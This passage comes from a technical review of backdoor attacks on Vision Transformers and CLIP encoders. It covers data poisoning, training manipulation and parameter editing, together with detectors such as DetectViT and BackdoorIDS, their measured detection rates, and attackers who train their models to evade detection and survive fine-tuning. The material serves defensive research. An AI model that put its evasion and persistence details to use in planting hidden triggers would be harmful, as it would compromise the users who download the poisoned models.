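
H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ

H is zero when a head puts all its attention on one patch and about 5.3 when it spreads its attention evenly over 196 patches. DetectViT calculates the variance of H across the heads in each layer and again takes the highest value. A faint trigger over the whole picture can raise this score, because some heads spread their attention over much of the trigger while others focus on its strongest parts.

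To set the limits, the defender runs 128 presumably clean pictures from any source through the model. The limit for each score is its average plus three standard deviations, and the detector flags an image that exceeds either one. Huang and colleagues tested both of their detectors on nine attacks, all on ViTs:

| Attack | Route | Caught by BackdoorIDS | False alarms | Caught by DetectViT | False alarms |
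|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | data poisoning | 80.8% | 9.7% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Label-Consistent | data poisoning | 14.6% | 25.5% | 94.0% | 6.5% |
| Low-Frequency | data poisoning | 0% | 26.0% | 93.4% | 7.1% |
| BadEncoder | training manipulation | 96.0% | 17.1% | 99.4% | 5.3% |
| Drupe | training manipulation | 95.1% | 22.1% | 95.6% | 4.4% |
| BadCLIP | training manipulation | 93.2% | 16.9% | 100% | 0.2% |
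| BadCLIP with a whole-image trigger | training manipulation | 45.0% | 12.8% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| BadVision | training manipulation | 96.0% | 16.0% | 96.0% | 3.0% |
| TrojViT, rebuilt | parameter editing | 5.0% | 10.8% | 90.8% | 5.9% |

DetectViT is the better and faster detector in these tests, taking at most about 0.02 seconds per image. But its false alarm rate depends on the calibration photographs. For BadCLIP, the rate was 0.17% with 128 nature photographs and 8.5% with 128 food photographs. DetectViT also needs a class token, which Swin Transformers don't have.

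The only result for parameter editing is for TrojViT, and it comes from an approximation of the attack. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small DeiT and put the backdoor in its classification head, but describe no bit flips. BackdoorIDS missed almost all of the triggered images because it uses only the encoder's output, and the encoder had no backdoor. DetectViT caught most of them, but it detected the trigger rather than the edited weights, because TrojViT's trigger is designed to attract the model's attention.

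Other forms of parameter editing might escape DetectViT. OneFlip's trigger only has to activate one neuron, and EDT replaces the tokens of a triggered image with those of an ordinary picture, so the later attention should look normal. BackdoorIDS might do better against EDT, because the output should change sharply when the masking covers the trigger. Neither detector seems to have been tested on these attacks.

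Huang and colleagues also tested attackers who train the model to keep DetectViT's scores low. When BadViT's attacker suppressed both scores, the attack still worked on every triggered image, but DetectViT caught them all and clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 40.7%. BadCLIP evaded detection, but its success rate fell to 14.9%. They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signals DetectViT measures without destroying the attack.

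The BadVision result doesn't fully support this. With only the entropy score suppressed, the attack still succeeded on 35% of triggered images, down from 99%, and DetectViT caught none. Some attackers might accept that lower rate. The tests also leave out AIBA and PASTA, which were designed to keep attention looking normal.

### What clean fine-tuning does to the backdoor

A user may fine-tune a model on clean images to repair it or adapt it to a new task. Adapting it usually means replacing the classification layer, which removes any backdoor that depends on specific weights in that layer, such as OneFlip's. A backdoor in the earlier layers can survive if the trigger still produces features that the new layer links to one class.

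The effect of a repair can also depend on how well the model already fits the clean images. Wu and colleagues studied this on a convolutional network with a clean-label attack. Fine-tuning changed the network's neurons much more at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 99% of the clean images correctly at the 5% rate and 92% at the 10% rate. They suggest that a model that already fits these images well changes little during fine-tuning, so more of the backdoor remains.

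There is little direct evidence on whether data-poisoning backdoors in ViTs survive later fine-tuning. Fine-Pruning almost eliminated BadViT's backdoor, but that test also included heavy pruning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The papers on BadViT, Megatron and the standard poisoning attacks don't appear to test what happens when someone downloads a poisoned ViT and adapts it to a new task with clean images. This gap is important because many people get their ViTs this way.

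There is more evidence on training manipulation, and the results vary widely. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of a CLIP encoder on aerial photographs, FAB's success rate fell by 97.9 points, to about 2%. On the same task, Poison-then-Hide's success rate rose to about 60%, because its attacker prepares the backdoor for fine-tuning. BadVision still succeeded 94.2% of the time after fine-tuning on clean pictures. An attacker who controls the training can therefore make a backdoor more durable, but this control doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will survive fine-tuning.

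For parameter editing, the best evidence comes from DF-LoGiT, whose backdoor survived Fine-Pruning with a short round of fine-tuning. Shen and colleagues pruned neurons in all 12 layers, not just the last. The neurons that carry the backdoor are among the most active in their layers on clean images, so Fine-Pruning leaves them in place. Whether the backdoor would survive longer fine-tuning or a new task is unknown.

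An attacker who flips bits in memory changes the model while it is running, after any fine-tuning is finished. Reloading the weights from an intact file should remove the backdoor, but the attacker could try to flip the bits again.

The table below compares the main checks. "Untested" means there seems to be no published result on a ViT. Percentages for the two detectors show the share of triggered images they caught in the nine-attack comparison, and percentages for masking and fine-tuning show the attack success rate that remained afterward.

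| Check | Data poisoning | Training manipulation | Edited checkpoint | Bits flipped in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the training images | possible if the user has them | no images to search | no images to search | no images to search |
| Checksum | no help if the publisher trained on the poison | reveals only a replaced checkpoint | reveals changes to a trusted original | works only on the copy in memory |
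| Weight detector of Karayalçin and colleagues | finds BPP, misses small local triggers | finds WaNet, if it counts here; otherwise untested | untested | untested |
| BackdoorIDS | 0% to 81% | 45% to 96% | 5% (rebuilt TrojViT) | untested |
| DetectViT | 93% to 100% | 96% to 100% | 91% (rebuilt TrojViT) | untested |
| Attention masking | 16% (hidden trigger) | 85% or more (AIBA) | 14% or 99%, depending on the number of patterns (DF-LoGiT) | untested |
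| Repair on clean images | 0.2%, with heavy pruning (BadViT) | 94% (BadVision) | 92.5% or more, with pruning (DF-LoGiT) | untested, but reloading the file should work |
| Fine-tuning every layer for a new task | untested | 2% (FAB) or about 60% (Poison-then-Hide), with CLIP on aerial photographs | untested | does not apply, because the flips come later |
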